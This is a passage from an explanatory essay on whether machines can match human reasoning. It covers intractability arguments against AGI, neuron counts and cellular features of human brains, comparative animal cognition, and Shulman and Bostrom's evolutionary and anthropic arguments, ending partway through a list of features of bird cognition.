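Human behaviour has a lot of structure that could make it easier to learn. Someone playing chess nearly always makes legal moves, and someone writing English rarely strings letters together at random. Guerzhoy says that van Rooij and her colleagues treat it as significant that the theorem covers only sources a computer can sample quickly. But that restriction still allows sources that scramble their output with a cryptographic function, and nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles those.

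A defender of the theorem might reply that people can carry out encryption with pen and paper. Guerzhoy answers that if the records include the steps they wrote down, the task may become much easier to learn. If the records leave out a secret key, nobody could learn to predict the coded messages, but that is little evidence about whether a machine could learn to think. He also notes that people may mostly follow procedures for which a program already exists.

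Learning methods have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to learn some kinds of pattern more easily than others. Convolutional networks, for example, look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which makes them easier to train on photographs. Guerzhoy thinks a proof about human-like AI would have to rule out a method whose biases happen to suit human behaviour. A 2024 report in Neerlandistiek on a talk by van Rooij describes the theorem more cautiously than her paper's abstract does. It says that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

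Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable, and he leaves open whether someone could repair their proof. He does not claim to have shown that machines can learn to think like people.

### Learners that already exist

Language models are a reason to doubt that human behaviour is among the hardest cases. Dr. Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better than chance. Language models choose each token from many thousands of possibilities and, far more often than chance would predict, pick one that a person might have written.

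Van Rooij and colleagues deny that any existing system meets even this low standard. They expect rigorous tests to show that AI systems behave very differently from people, and say that the errors must occur in exponentially many situations. They can also point out that their theorem concerns how the resources needed for learning grow as situations become more complex, so success at one level of complexity cannot refute it. But for the same reason, we cannot tell from NP-hardness alone at what level learning would require too many resources, and that level might be below the complexity of ordinary life or far above it.

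In a 2026 article, van Rooij and Guest still call AI systems decoys that cannot realistically approximate human thinking in a reliable, general way. In Radboud University's announcement of the article, van Rooij says that researchers cannot rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code".

Children are another difficulty for van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion. A child learns to talk, bargain and tell jokes from a few years of examples, so at least one kind of learner can acquire human behaviour with a reasonable amount of time and data. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution gave the child's brain the right inductive biases before she was born. But evolution had billions of years and did not have to imitate a record of human behaviour, so its success does not show that engineers can find those biases in a few decades.

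### Whether either argument needs a special brain

Landgrebe and Smith's argument applies as much to a mouse's brain and to the weather as to a human brain. Their conclusion resembles the claim that the brain is non-computable, but it is about a limit on what people can know rather than on what a computer could run.

Landgrebe and Smith think that brains can cope with new situations and machines cannot. Complexity alone cannot explain this difference because, as Rapaport notes, they count steam engines and computers among the systems too complex to analyse fully, and engineers have built both. To explain it, Landgrebe and Smith would need to identify something that brains have and machines must lack.

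Van Rooij and colleagues assume even less about the brain. They grant that it computes, and their proof allows every human thought process to be fast. The proof uses no facts about people, which is why Guerzhoy could replace human behaviour with photographs. To repair the proof, someone would have to show that human behaviour is about as hard to learn as a good code is to break. That would be a remarkable discovery about people, but a brain could be unusually built, efficient and the product of great luck without producing behaviour that is so hard to learn.

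## How the human brain and human thinking differ from those of other animals

If the human brain has parts that no other brain has, engineers might have to copy them before a machine could reason as well as people do. Researchers have to compare the human brain with the brains of other animals to find out whether it has such parts.

Some animals have heavier brains than people do. A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, an African elephant's about three times as much, and a blue whale's about 9 kilograms. Many researchers have therefore compared brain weight with body weight, and the human brain is about seven times as heavy as they would expect for a mammal of our size. The neuroscientist Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, distrusts this measure and counted neurons instead. She points out that capuchin monkeys have much larger brains for their bodies than gorillas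 do, but gorillas do better on cognitive tests.

### Counting neurons

Textbooks used to say that the human brain has 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells. In 2007, Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent asked senior neuroscientists where these numbers came from, and none could name a study.

Neurons are much more crowded in some parts of the brain than in others, so a count from a few thin slices can be badly wrong. To avoid this problem, Herculano-Houzel and Lent divide the brain into regions and break down the tissue of each one until only the cell nuclei are left, floating in liquid. After mixing the liquid, they count the nuclei in a small sample under a microscope and multiply. Each cell has one nucleus, so if a ten-thousandth of the liquid contains 500 nuclei, the region had about five million cells. A stain that sticks to a protein found in most neurons shows which nuclei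 came from neurons.

By the time of Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), her group had used this method on more than 30 species. The table compares the human count with the counts she would expect in a rodent brain and a primate brain weighing 1.5 kilograms each.

| | Expected of a rodent | Expected of a primate | Counted in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
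| Other cells | 46 billion | 112 billion | 85 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |

She calculated the primate column from other primates only, so the human brain was a fair test of the rule. It had 8% fewer neurons than she predicted, and she concluded that it is a scaled-up primate brain. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that people associate with thinking, makes up 82% of the human brain's weight but has only 19% of its neurons, about the same share as in many other mammals.

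The human brain as a whole fits the primate pattern more closely than its parts do. Herculano-Houzel describes the human cortex as slightly below expectations, but its 16 billion neurons are more than a third below the expected 25 billion. If the human cortex is an exception among primates, it has fewer neurons than expected, so a surplus of neurons there can't explain human intelligence.

### Rodent brains and primate brains

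Rodent brains with more neurons also have larger neurons on average, while in primates the average size stays about the same. Herculano-Houzel found that brain weight grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.55 in rodents and 1.06 in primates. With ten times as many neurons, a rodent brain is therefore about 35 times as heavy and a primate brain about 11 times as heavy.

The capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons. A rodent with 86 billion neurons would have about 54 times as many. Rodent brain weight grows with the number of neurons to the power of 1.55, so its brain would weigh about 480 times as much, or 36 kilograms. Herculano-Houzel's figure is 35 kilograms, nearly four times the weight of a blue whale's brain. The capuchin monkey, a primate, has a 52-gram brain with 3.7 billion neurons. A primate with 86 billion would have 23 times as many,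 and by the scaling rule for primates its brain would weigh about 1.4 kilograms, close to the weight of a human brain.

Humans have so many neurons because they are primates, whose brains pack neurons densely, and because they have the largest brain of any primate. Gorilla brains are also densely packed, but they are about a third as large.

### Doubts about the count

The mathematician Goriely (2024) objects in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from only four brains, all from men. The individual counts ranged from about 79 to 95 billion. Because the sample is so small, his 95% confidence interval for the male average is wide, from 73 to 99 billion.

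Goriely found only one other count of the whole brain. Lent's group used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of 67 billion neurons, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter, but adjusting for weight raises their average only to about 79 billion, and among the women, heavier brains did not have more neurons than lighter ones. Goriely thinks that age, sex or undetected errors in the method might contribute to the difference, but the cause is unknown. He concludes that we do not know how many neurons a human brain has.

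Goriely's criticism weakens the claim that people have almost exactly as many neurons as the primate rule predicts. For a brain as heavy as the women's, the rule predicts about 81 billion neurons, and their average was 17% below that. But the rodent rule predicts only about 11 billion, so even if the lower count is right, the human brain is clearly built like a primate's. Goriely adds that the counts for other species have the same sampling problem, which makes both rules less certain than their precise exponents suggest.

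Neuron counts also vary widely from person to person. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the cortex in which people had from 7 to 32 billion neurons, and in each study some people had at least twice as many as others. Herculano-Houzel warns against concluding that people with more neurons are cleverer. She thinks differences between people probably depend more on the connections between their neurons and on what they have learned.

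### Elephants, whales and ravens

The African elephant is evidence against the idea that more neurons simply means more intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a person's. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, perhaps because of the elephant's unusual senses and movements, which left about six billion in the rest of the brain, including the cortex. People have far more neurons in the cortex than elephants do, so they rank well ahead if only those neurons count towards intelligence.

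Whales are a problem for this solution. According to *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026), the pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex (the largest part of the cortex), more than twice as many as a person. The researchers who counted them used a different method from Herculano-Houzel's, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but an error large enough to put people ahead would be surprising. Pilot whales may be much better at reasoning than anyone has been able to test, and nobody has recorded from a whale's brain while it did anything complicated. If they are not better at reasoning, the arrangement of the neurons must matter as well as their number.

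Ravens, which belong to the crow family, do about as well as great apes on some tests of planning, though their brains weigh only 14 grams. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) reports that a raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds roughly to the cortex. A capuchin monkey has about as many in its cortex, and apes have several times as many.

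The number of neurons is still a better guide to an animal's intelligence than brain weight. It explains, for example, why a capuchin monkey is more intelligent than a capybara, which has a larger brain but fewer neurons. If the number of neurons were what makes people reason better than other animals, a machine would need many units and connections to match human reasoning, but nothing found only in human brains.

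### Whether one human neuron does more

A human neuron might also compute more than another animal's. In a July 2026 press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, Steigman (2026) announced that human neurons are capable of much more complex computations than those of other mammals. Dolan (2026) reported the same in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*. Both describe a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Ido Aizenbud, Daniela Yoeli and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who compared human neurons with rat neurons. All 24 neuron models on their data page, Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, are of human or rat neurons.

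The preprint *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* describes how Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues built detailed computer models from the shapes of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell in the cortex. They put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every thousandth of a millimetre of each model's dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Then they stimulated each model at random in 12,000 ten-second simulations.

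Next, they trained an artificial neural network to predict from the same input when the model neuron would fire. The network always had three layers of 128 units. The worse the network predicted the firing, the higher the neuron scored on their functional complexity index. The index runs from 0 for a neuron that the network imitates almost perfectly to 1 for one that it imitates poorly.

The human neurons scored 0.38 on average and the rat neurons 0.22, and every human neuron scored higher than every rat neuron. Despite this difference, the network imitated both very well. If you picked one millisecond in which a neuron fired and another in which it did not, the network would rate the first as more likely to contain the firing about 99.7% of the time for rat neurons and 99.4% of the time for human ones, which means it made twice as many errors with the human neurons.

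Part of the difference comes from size. Across the 24 cells, total dendrite area accounted for 74% of the variation in scores. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that the dendrites of a human neuron in the upper layers of the cortex total 11.6 millimetres in length on average, compared with 5.5 in rodents. In the models, longer dendrites also meant more synapses, so the network had more inputs to process.

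The rest comes from the synapses. Some of their receptors, called NMDA receptors, let in more current when the voltage is already high, so neighbouring synapses that are active together strengthen each other's effect. This strengthening sets in more abruptly in people. In one human model neuron, the response jumped once about 35 synapses on the same branch were active together. When the researchers gave it rat synapses, the response stayed roughly proportional to the number of active synapses, up to 50. When all 24 models had rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher, but by much less.

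The researchers found almost the same ranking of neurons with a two-layer network as with a seven-layer one, so the ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of network. But they tested models, not living cells, and the evidence that human NMDA receptors respond more steeply is disputed. They also measured how hard a neuron is to imitate, which is different from how useful it is, just as a pendulum hanging from another pendulum is very hard to predict but doesn't solve any problems.

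Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, finds that pyramidal neurons have remarkably similar electrical properties and circuits across mammals, which is a reason not to read too much into a comparison with rats. She agrees that dendrites are longer in people, but notes that this is true of most large-brained species. Until someone calculates the index for a chimpanzee or an elephant, the results could reflect a difference between large and small brains.

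If human neurons are more powerful than any other animal's, a machine made of simple units would need more units to do the work of each neuron. In the experiment, fewer than 400 artificial units closely imitated a model human neuron, which suggests that more complex neurons would make a brain harder to copy, but not impossible.

### Fewer ion channels

The best evidence that human neurons are unusual concerns ion channels, the pores in a cell's membrane that control its voltage by letting charged atoms through. Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2018) recorded directly from human and rat dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's inputs, in *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons*. The human dendrites had fewer channels for their area, and signals in one part had less effect on the rest of the cell. Separate branches may therefore be able to process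 their inputs more independently.

Comparing only two species cannot show which one is unusual. In 2021, Lou Beaulieu-Laroche, Mark Harnett and colleagues at MIT published a comparison of ten. According to MIT News, these ranged from the tiny Etruscan shrew to humans and included two monkeys, the marmoset and the macaque. The researchers measured two kinds of potassium channel and a channel that carries both potassium and sodium in large pyramidal neurons from the same layer of the cortex.

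A thick branch has less membrane for its volume than a thin one, so a cortex with large neurons would have fewer channels overall if all neurons had the same number per area of membrane. In nine of the species, larger neurons make up for this by having more channels per area. As a result, a cubic millimetre of cortex can carry about the same total current in a shrew as in a macaque. *One Disorder, Two Brains* puts the human value at about a quarter of what this pattern predicts.

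Moving charged atoms back across the membrane takes energy, so neurons with fewer channels should use less of it. Medical Xpress (2021) quotes Harnett's idea that human brains stopped following a building plan that had limited the size of the cortex. Werbos and Wack suggest that the saved energy may go to connections between distant parts of the brain. Both ideas are guesses about where the energy goes, and nobody has measured this.

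The human samples came from epilepsy surgery, because surgeons cannot take living brain tissue from healthy people for research. *Distinctive biophysical features of human cell-types* reports no connection between the shapes of these patients' neurons and the severity or duration of their disease. This suggests that epilepsy did not alter the neurons' shapes, but it might still have affected the number of channels. The study included no apes, and if chimpanzees have equally few channels, the feature cannot explain why people reason better than chimpanzees.

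Saving energy matters a lot to an animal that has to find its own food, but a machine with a power supply could do without this feature.

### Genes that only people have

Human DNA contains several genes that formed when a stretch of older DNA was copied, often incompletely. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* describes what some of them do in the developing brain. NOTCH2NL helps the cells that produce neurons renew themselves, so they can produce neurons for longer. ARHGAP11B and TBC1D3 increase the number of these cells. SRGAP2C makes synapses mature more slowly and increases their density.

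The human gene ARHGAP11B arose about five million years ago, according to *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes*. Researchers have tested its effects by adding it to animals that lack it. Florio and colleagues (2015) gave it to mouse embryos, whose cortex is normally smooth, and in about half of them the cortex began to fold. Heide and colleagues (2020) gave it to marmoset fetuses, which developed a larger and more folded neocortex. These experiments show that a single human gene can enlarge another animal's brain, but not that it improves the animal's reasoning. Heide and colleagues did not let the marmosets be born, so their reasoning could not be tested.

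The human neocortex is three times the size of a chimpanzee's, as *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance* notes, and genes such as NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB probably help explain why. Some of these genes may not be as exclusively human as they seem, because NOTCH2NL most likely multiplied separately in chimpanzees and gorillas too. Most of their known effects are on how many neurons the brain produces and how those neurons mature. If the genes do nothing else, a machine needs no equivalent, because engineers can choose how many units to include.

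### More of the same abilities

Comparing human and animal brains cannot show what people do with their extra neurons. Since Darwin, psychologists who compare human and animal thinking have asked whether the two differ in degree or in kind.

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that human thinking differs from that of other animals in degree. In their view, evolution gave people a larger general capacity to process information and share it between memory, attention and learning, and people did not need a new mental organ for language, number or logic. A larger capacity can make entirely new behaviour possible. Someone who can remember only two instructions at a time cannot follow a recipe in which the third step depends on the first two, however often she tries. An observer might think she lacked a special ability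 to cook.

In 2020, Ferrigno, Cantlon, Piantadosi and a colleague tested the ability to put one structure inside another of the same kind, which many people had considered uniquely human. English speakers do this when they say "The dog the cat scratched ran away." The researchers taught people and monkeys to touch brackets on a screen in a nested order, with one pair inside another, and then gave them new combinations. American adults, adults from an indigenous group in Bolivia and children aged three to five all tended to nest the new brackets correctly without further help. The monkeys did so only after extra training.

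The result fits a difference of degree, since the monkeys could find the pattern but took longer. They may not have grasped nesting itself, though. With four brackets, an animal might succeed with simpler habits, such as touching the opening brackets first and then closing the most recent one. In 2022, Liao and colleagues reported that two crows did about as well as the children and better than the monkeys on a similar task. A crow's brain is far smaller than a monkey's, so Cantlon and Piantadosi would have to explain how it has enough capacity.

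If they are right, a machine needs more memory and processing power, which engineers know how to add, and a way of using them for many different tasks. It needs no special module for reasoning.

### Relations between relations

In *Darwin's Mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that human thinking differs in kind from that of other animals. Many animals notice relations between things they can see, such as one stone being larger than another. According to Penn and his colleagues, only people can reason about the relation itself, regardless of which things it connects. A child who understands that a captain is to a ship as a head teacher is to a school has matched two roles, even though captains and head teachers look very little like each other.

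Psychologists often use a matching game to test whether an animal can recognize relations such as sameness. The player sees a sample set of identical pictures and has to choose another set of identical pictures over a set of pictures that are all different. None of the sample pictures appear in either choice, so the player can match only the relation. In 2001, Fagot, Wasserman and Young taught the game to two baboons using sets of 16 pictures, and the baboons could still play it with new pictures.

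Penn and his colleagues think the baboons did something simpler than the reasoning about relations that their choices seem to show. A baboon could judge how varied each display looks. Variety can be measured in bits. A set of 16 identical pictures has zero bits, 16 different pictures have four, and two different pictures have only one. If baboons rely on variety, they should find small sets harder. Fagot and his colleagues changed the number of pictures in the sample and found that variety played a large part in the baboons' choices. Two people who played the same game behaved similarly in some ways, but seemed to use another process as well.

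Later experiments have blurred the line between people and animals. Fagot and Thompson (2011) trained 29 baboons with sets of only two pictures, and six learned the game. In 2015, Smirnova and colleagues found that two crows could play it without training on relations, once they had learned to match identical cards. A sceptic can still answer that even pairs of pictures differ in variety, and that the animals may have matched them on that basis. To rule this out, animals would have to match roles, such as the giver and the receiver in two different exchanges, which is much harder to test without language.

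Cantlon and Piantadosi can explain the same failures by limits on memory. Comparing two relations means keeping at least four things in mind, and an animal might fail because it can't hold that many at once. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need tasks that demand the same amount of memory but differ in whether they require reasoning about roles. If animals did badly only on the tasks that require it, Penn and his colleagues would have a much better case.

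If they are right, a bigger machine might not be enough to match human reasoning. It would also have to keep track of roles separately from whatever fills them, so that it could tell "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog" and apply what it knows about chasing to two animals it had never met. This requirement concerns how a machine organises information, and a machine can meet it without brain tissue. Holyoak and John Hummel had already built a small neural network, LISA, that links roles to their fillers by activating the relevant units at the same time. It is a separate question whether this ability has to be designed in or can develop when a large network learns from examples.

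### Learning from other people

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2015), in *The Secret of Our Success*, thinks both sides give too much credit to individual brains. He argues that people do well mainly because they learn from one another and build up useful knowledge over generations. He gives the example of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in central Australia in 1861. They made flour from a local plant called nardoo, but didn't follow all the steps that the local Yandruwandha people used to make it safe. Although they ate plenty of it, they died. They had the same kind of brain as the people who had lived there for thousands of years, but lacked the knowledge those people had built up.

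Henrich relies on an experiment by Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues (2007), who gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tests about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the right tool, the children got 71% right and the chimpanzees 68%. On social tests, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution, the children got 74% right and the chimpanzees 36%. In one task, a person showed how to open a tube with a treat inside. Children usually copied her, while apes often tried to bite or pull the tube open.

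The comparison was not entirely fair to the apes, because the tester was always human and so only the children were learning from a member of their own species. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins have argued that differences in upbringing could also explain much of the gap, since the children had spent their lives in human families. These objections apply less easily to the physical tests, which suggest that children start with an ordinary ape's understanding of objects, at least as far as these tests can measure it, and move ahead later. Culture need not be the only reason for this, because children's brains are still developing at that age.

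Culture alone cannot explain the difference between human and ape thinking either, since chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn algebra. Henrich accepts that people have evolved brains unusually good at learning from others. He argues that culture itself favoured such brains, because people who learned well from their neighbours had more surviving children. His view therefore still requires some difference between human and ape brains, though perhaps a modest one.

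To match people in this way, a machine would need access to what people have already worked out and the ability to learn from it. Large language models get much of this knowledge from their training text, but they would have a harder time with knowledge that nobody writes down, such as how dough should feel when it is ready. To keep up with human societies over the long run, machines would also need a way to test new ideas and pass on the ones that work. In Henrich's view, the fair comparison for a machine is with a whole community, because a single person without the community's knowledge can do very little.

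### How general human intelligence is

All three views assume that human intelligence is remarkably general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), a paper co-written by the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, argues instead that people are specialised, so "able to do everything a human can do" is a poor definition of general intelligence. People think of themselves as general because they rarely notice the problems they cannot handle. They recognise a friend's face instantly but struggle to multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads.

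In a public exchange in late 2025, LeCun made this point mathematically. The nerve from one eye has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different patterns to the brain. A yes-or-no judgement, such as whether the scene contains a cat, assigns an answer to every pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible judgements. LeCun estimated that about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits would be enough to describe all the connections in a brain. There are then at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains, so human brains could make only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible judgements.

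The calculation is right, but it applies to every finite machine, including the largest computer anyone could build. Nearly all the judgements it counts are also useless, because they sort patterns into "yes" and "no" without any regularity. The calculation shows that no physical system can learn everything, but not that people are narrow compared with other animals or existing machines.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any practical system has to specialise to some extent, but said the brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Achievements such as calculus partly support him. LeCun answered that their disagreement was mostly about words. He granted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but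 said people would be hopelessly inefficient at most computations.

This disagreement affects what a machine must do to match human reasoning. If people are specialists, a machine can match them without being truly general, because it only has to cover the limited range of things people do well. Engineers could do that with several specialised systems. LeCun and his colleagues would rather aim for machines that learn new skills quickly and surpass people at the tasks that matter. If Hassabis is right, specialised systems would fall short as soon as people took up a new kind of problem, as they did when they invented chess, tax law and computer programming. A machine would need to be able to learn new kinds of problems as they arise.

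## What the evolution of human intelligence says about machines

Evolution produced human reasoning without a plan. Genes changed at random, and the animals that coped best with their surroundings left the most offspring. Some writers conclude that engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce intelligence too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to flight. Long before people built aeroplanes, birds, bats and insects showed that things heavier than air could fly.

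Chalmers argues from two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, people can do it too, before long. He clarifies both premises by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so anyone who thinks evolution needed supernatural help or extraordinary luck has to reject the first. Few biologists believe in supernatural help, so the serious dispute is about luck.

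### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom point out that the argument comes in two versions, which need different evidence. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then it was not very hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it was not very hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

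The third premise needs support from outside biology, because engineers do not always succeed where evolution has. Aeroplanes fly faster than any bird, but nobody has built a machine that grows from a seed as an oak does. Someone who is very confident in engineers hardly needs the argument, because she already expects them to solve problems that evolution could not.

The other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, has the same first two premises but a more specific claim about engineers, that computers will soon be fast enough for them to run evolution again and get similar results.

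### Replaying evolution on a computer

An evolutionary algorithm makes many versions of a program, tests them all, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats. To estimate how much computation it would take to repeat the evolution of nervous systems this way, Shulman and Bostrom start with the number of neurons alive at any one time. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10²⁵.

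Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. A computer that replayed a billion years in one year would have to run 10⁹ times faster than life. With very simple model neurons, which take about 1,000 FLOP/s each, it would need:

10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP/s

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the neuron models are. The lower end looks about a thousand times too low, since their own inputs give 10³⁴ even with the crudest models. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 reached 10¹⁶. At the rate computers were then improving, it would take about 140 years to get from there to 10³⁷ and almost 190 to get to 10⁴⁴.

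Engineers could probably produce intelligence with far fewer resources than evolution used, because natural selection is wasteful. Larger brains can be a disadvantage because they use more energy and take longer to mature, and in a very dangerous place an animal may die before it benefits from what it learns. Much of natural selection also acted on traits unrelated to thinking, such as parasites' ability to infect hosts and hosts' ability to resist them. Harmful mutations that have killed animals many times before keep recurring. An engineer could select for intelligence alone, avoid changes that never work, and set gradually harder tests.

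An engineer might also not need to simulate whole lives, since a few minutes of puzzles may show how clever a simulated animal is. A sceptic can reply that general intelligence evolves only in a world as rich as the real one, which a programmer would have to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best training ground for abstract reasoning is a close copy of nature, but they cannot say how far all these shortcuts would reduce the computation needed. They write that it might fall by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). It would have to fall by 21 to bring 10³⁷ within reach of the 2012 supercomputer. They conclude that this version of the argument probably fails.

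All these figures are also for a single replay of evolution, which might not produce intelligence. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a billion, engineers might have to simulate a billion planets before one of them produced it.

### Why our own existence proves so little

Both versions assume that human intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce. This doesn't follow from the fact that we exist, although it seems to.

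People who study the history of life can't work out how likely intelligence was to evolve just from the fact that it evolved on Earth, because they could only live on a planet where it did. This bias is called an observation selection effect. A reporter who interviews only lottery winners has the same problem. Everyone she meets has won, whether the odds were one in ten or one in ten million, so she can't work out the odds by counting winners.

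In Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence scenario, workable designs for intelligence are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In their Non-hard Intelligence scenario, small improvements lead all the way from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In either scenario, every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet.

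### Ten rooms or a thousand

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You are one of these people, and you know all this. Then you find out that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

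Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if someone had picked you at random from all the observers who actually exist. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had a 1% chance of being there if it landed tails. Once you learn that your room is one of the first ten, heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails.

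The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence that there are many observers. A thousand people give a hundred times as many chances for you to be one of them as ten people do, so before you see your number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Learning your number favours heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel out.

| Chance of heads | Before you know your room | After you learn it is one of the first ten |
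|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| Self-Sampling with Self-Indication | 1/101 | 1/2 |

A well-known weakness of the Self-Sampling Assumption is that you must choose which observers to count, a group philosophers call the reference class. If you count only people who have learned they are in the first ten rooms, your room number is no evidence about the coin, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Adding the Self-Indication Assumption largely removes this problem, because a larger reference class makes your existence more likely and your particular situation less typical by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

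### What the two assumptions say about evolution

If you use only the Self-Sampling Assumption, and your reference class is intelligent beings that evolved, our existence is not evidence about whether intelligence evolves on many planets or few. In both cases, all such beings come from planets where it evolved. But you can still learn from traits that observers did not need in order to evolve. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation, the way bats find objects by sound, evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Echolocation evolved on Earth, so 100% is now a hundred times as likely as 1%.

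The Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports the evolutionary argument. Non-hard Intelligence would produce about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilisations like ours as Hard Intelligence would, so the assumption makes it 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Even if biologists found evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, Non-hard Intelligence would still be ahead by a factor of 10⁹⁷⁶. The assumption does not favour extremely easy intelligence, though. Our civilisation appeared when the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, few civilisations would have arrived as late as ours.

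Many people are suspicious of an assumption that draws so much certainty from so little observation. Critics imagine a presumptuous philosopher who tells physicists not to run an experiment because the theory with more observers must be true. The assumption also implies that anyone who gives any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many people like us should be certain that we live in one.

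*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) proposes a method that avoids this result. The method calculates the probability that a person with exactly your memories exists and is the one picked at random. Suppose that Alice was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. A larger Welsh population makes it more likely that somebody exactly like her exists, while a larger total population makes it less likely that she is the one picked. The product of these two probabilities depends only on the Welsh share of the total. If she began by thinking every share equally likely, the probability that Wales has the larger population rises from 1/2 to 3/4, but she learns nothing about the total population from her birth alone.

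Under this method, our existence does not automatically favour a universe full of intelligent life, so anyone who rejects the Self-Indication Assumption needs evidence from the history of life that would look different if intelligence were easy to evolve. The method is a recent proposal, and philosophers have not settled the matter.

### Clever animals on distant branches

The selection effect guarantees only that everything necessary for human intelligence evolved at least once among our ancestors. When part of it also evolved independently in other animals, which biologists call convergent evolution, that is good evidence that the change was not very hard.

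Octopuses, the most distant example, last shared an ancestor with people at least 560 million years ago. That ancestor was a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses have good memories, signal to each other visually and use tools. Crows and people last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number.

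So once simple nervous systems exist, complex learning, memory and tool use probably do not require extraordinary luck to evolve. But Shulman and Bostrom see several ways luck could still have played a part. All these animals live on the same planet, which may be unusually favourable. They also inherited neurons from the same worm, and perhaps other helpful features that nobody has noticed. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many animals, but all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

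An octopus's brain may work in a way that cannot develop much further, like Deep Blue's method for chess. No other living animal reasons as well as people do, but this is limited evidence that the human brain is special, because people have driven many species to extinction and now occupy the niche that another tool-making species might have filled.

Slides by Shulman on MIRI's website set out three explanations that fit the evidence from animals. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily. The step from a chimpanzee, crow or octopus to a person may be very hard. Or the worm's nervous system may have been unusually easy to build on, and if it had not been, we would not exist to notice. We cannot determine which is right by studying clever animals, since none of them has reached human-level intelligence.

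### How differently birds do it

Recent research on birds has made their case more informative. Crows and parrots match great apes on some tests with far smaller brains, and a 2025 review, *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, lists four features that birds may need for such complex thinking:

- many neurons in the areas that combine information;
- a region that works like the prefrontal cortex of mammals, which is important for planning;
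- a rich supply of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards, to the areas that combine information;
- patterns of neural activity that keep information in mind for a short time.

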